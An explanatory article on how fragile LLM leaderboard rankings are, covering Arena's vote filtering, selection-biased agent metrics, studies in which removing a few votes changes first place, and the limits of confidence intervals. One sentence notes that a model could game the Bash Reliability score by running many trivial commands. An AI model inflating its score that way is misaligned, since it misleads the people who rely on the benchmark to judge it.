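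Arena also filters votes by prompt. In October 2025, it removed prompts that only looked like code from its coding category, and applied the new rule to old votes as well. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason in the changelog. Such changes can be improvements, but they can also change a model's rank without any new votes.

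Besides the two biases that Arena corrects for, the battles it creates from one-model chats changed the overall mix of battles in 2026. These battles follow an earlier conversation and contain more long queries, hard prompts, coding and detailed instructions. Arena retroactively added votes from March to May, so older scores could shift too.

These battles also have no ties, because Arena discards any in which the user skips the vote. Suppose a model wins 40% of ordinary battles against a rival, loses 30% and ties 30%. Counting ties as half a win puts it 35 rating points ahead. If the people who would have called a tie skip the vote instead, its lead grows to 50 points. The two bias terms don't correct for the missing ties or the harder prompts.

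### Scores that start counting after a mistake

Two scores on Arena's Agent leaderboard show how choosing the wrong cases can reverse a comparison. The old Steerability score counted only the turns that followed a user's correction. Here is how that could work out for two invented models:

| | Careful model | Careless model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sessions | 100 | 100 |
| Sessions with a mistake | 4 | 30 |
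| Mistakes fixed after correction | 2 | 24 |
| Score based on corrections only | 50% | 80% |
| Sessions that ended well | 98 | 94 |

The careless model gets the better old score even though it does worse on what users care about. Its mistakes may include many simple, easily corrected slips, while the careful model fails only on the hardest tasks. Dropping battles that contain refusals causes a similar error, since in both cases the model's own behaviour determines which cases count towards its score.

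The old score for failed commands, Bash Recovery, had the same fault, because it counted how many turns a model needed to recover from a command-line error. It also counted any later successful command as a recovery, even an unrelated one. Its simple rules sometimes classified an empty search as a failure and missed errors hidden inside longer commands.

Its replacement, Bash Reliability, measures failures per command, and an LLM judge decides what counts as a failure. Many models' scores shifted. The new version is better, but the judge can make mistakes, and a model could lower its failure rate just by running many trivial commands.

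### Two votes out of 57,477

Small changes to the votes matter because the top models are so close. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change first place. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and refitted the ratings to confirm the change.

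In an early Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two votes was enough to swap the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, once on packaging Python code and once on C++ projects for a student's CV. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which predicted that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4's answer both times.

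*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to reversing votes and adding new ones. The table combines results from both teams. When ranks are based on intervals, models can share first place, and a change means that a model joins or leaves the group in first place.

| Data | Votes or games | Removals that change first place | Removals, interval-based ranks | Reversals that change first place |
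|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 | 12 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 | – |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | – | 15 |

Both searches are approximate, so fewer changes may be enough. On Chatbot Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed five votes to change the leader, while Huang and colleagues removed two. Adding nine votes also changed the leader.

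Removing two votes was enough to change the leader because the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied. If a model has about 2,000 battles, removing one surprising loss raises its rating by only about a third of a point. Any ranking that orders such close competitors will be this fragile, as the basketball results show. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 of them, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. After they took the second-placed model out of the data, changing the leader required 38 removals.

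MT-Bench was the most robust of the AI datasets. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its expert voters and carefully designed questions, but it also compares only six models, which may have larger gaps between them.

Removing a whole model changes the ranking more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted every battle involving the most influential model in the Chatbot Arena data, which made up 6.2% of the votes, 28 models changed rank and one moved ten places. This is a more drastic change than retiring a model, because Arena normally keeps a retired model's old battles in the fit.

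### Vote margins and presentation effects

Today's text ranking has far more votes, but its top places are still close. It has 9.2 million votes for 427 models, so the average model has about 43,000 battles. By a rough calculation, removing around 500 well-chosen votes would erase a seven-point lead between two models with that many battles. That is about 0.005% of all votes, not much more than the share needed in the early data.

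Presentation can move a model this far without anyone tampering with votes. In Arena's 2024 fit, one standard deviation of extra length added 43 points, so a model whose answers are only a sixth of a standard deviation longer than its rivals' gains seven points. Someone would have to remove about 3,000 well-chosen votes to move a model by the full 43 points.

Style control reduces this problem, but its errors are large enough to matter. If the correct length coefficient were 0.20 instead of 0.249, style control would subtract about nine points too many from a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer.

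### What confidence intervals leave out

A ranking that takes intervals into account is harder to change. Across their datasets, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed on average 13 times as many changes to reverse the order of two neighbouring models when they also required that the models' intervals not overlap after the reversal. It is therefore reasonable to treat models with overlapping intervals as roughly tied.

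But the intervals are accurate only if the votes are independent draws from the right population. Huang and colleagues point out that the same person may vote many times. If each voter casts ten votes on a model and those votes have a correlation of 0.1, the true interval is 38% wider than the usual one. The intervals also don't account for developers choosing their luckiest variant, shifts in what people ask, or later changes to the filter.

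They also depend on the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that one number per model predicts every matchup. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Battles between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predicted, perhaps because voters focus on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but the correction matters to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one.

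When an LLM is the judge, the usual confidence intervals also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the correct value less often as the number of comparisons grew, because more data shrinks the interval but not the error from relying on one judge. In a safety test, differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the results, and the wording of the judge's prompt for less than 0.5%. For the same number of extra verdicts, adding judges would have helped more in that test than adding questions.
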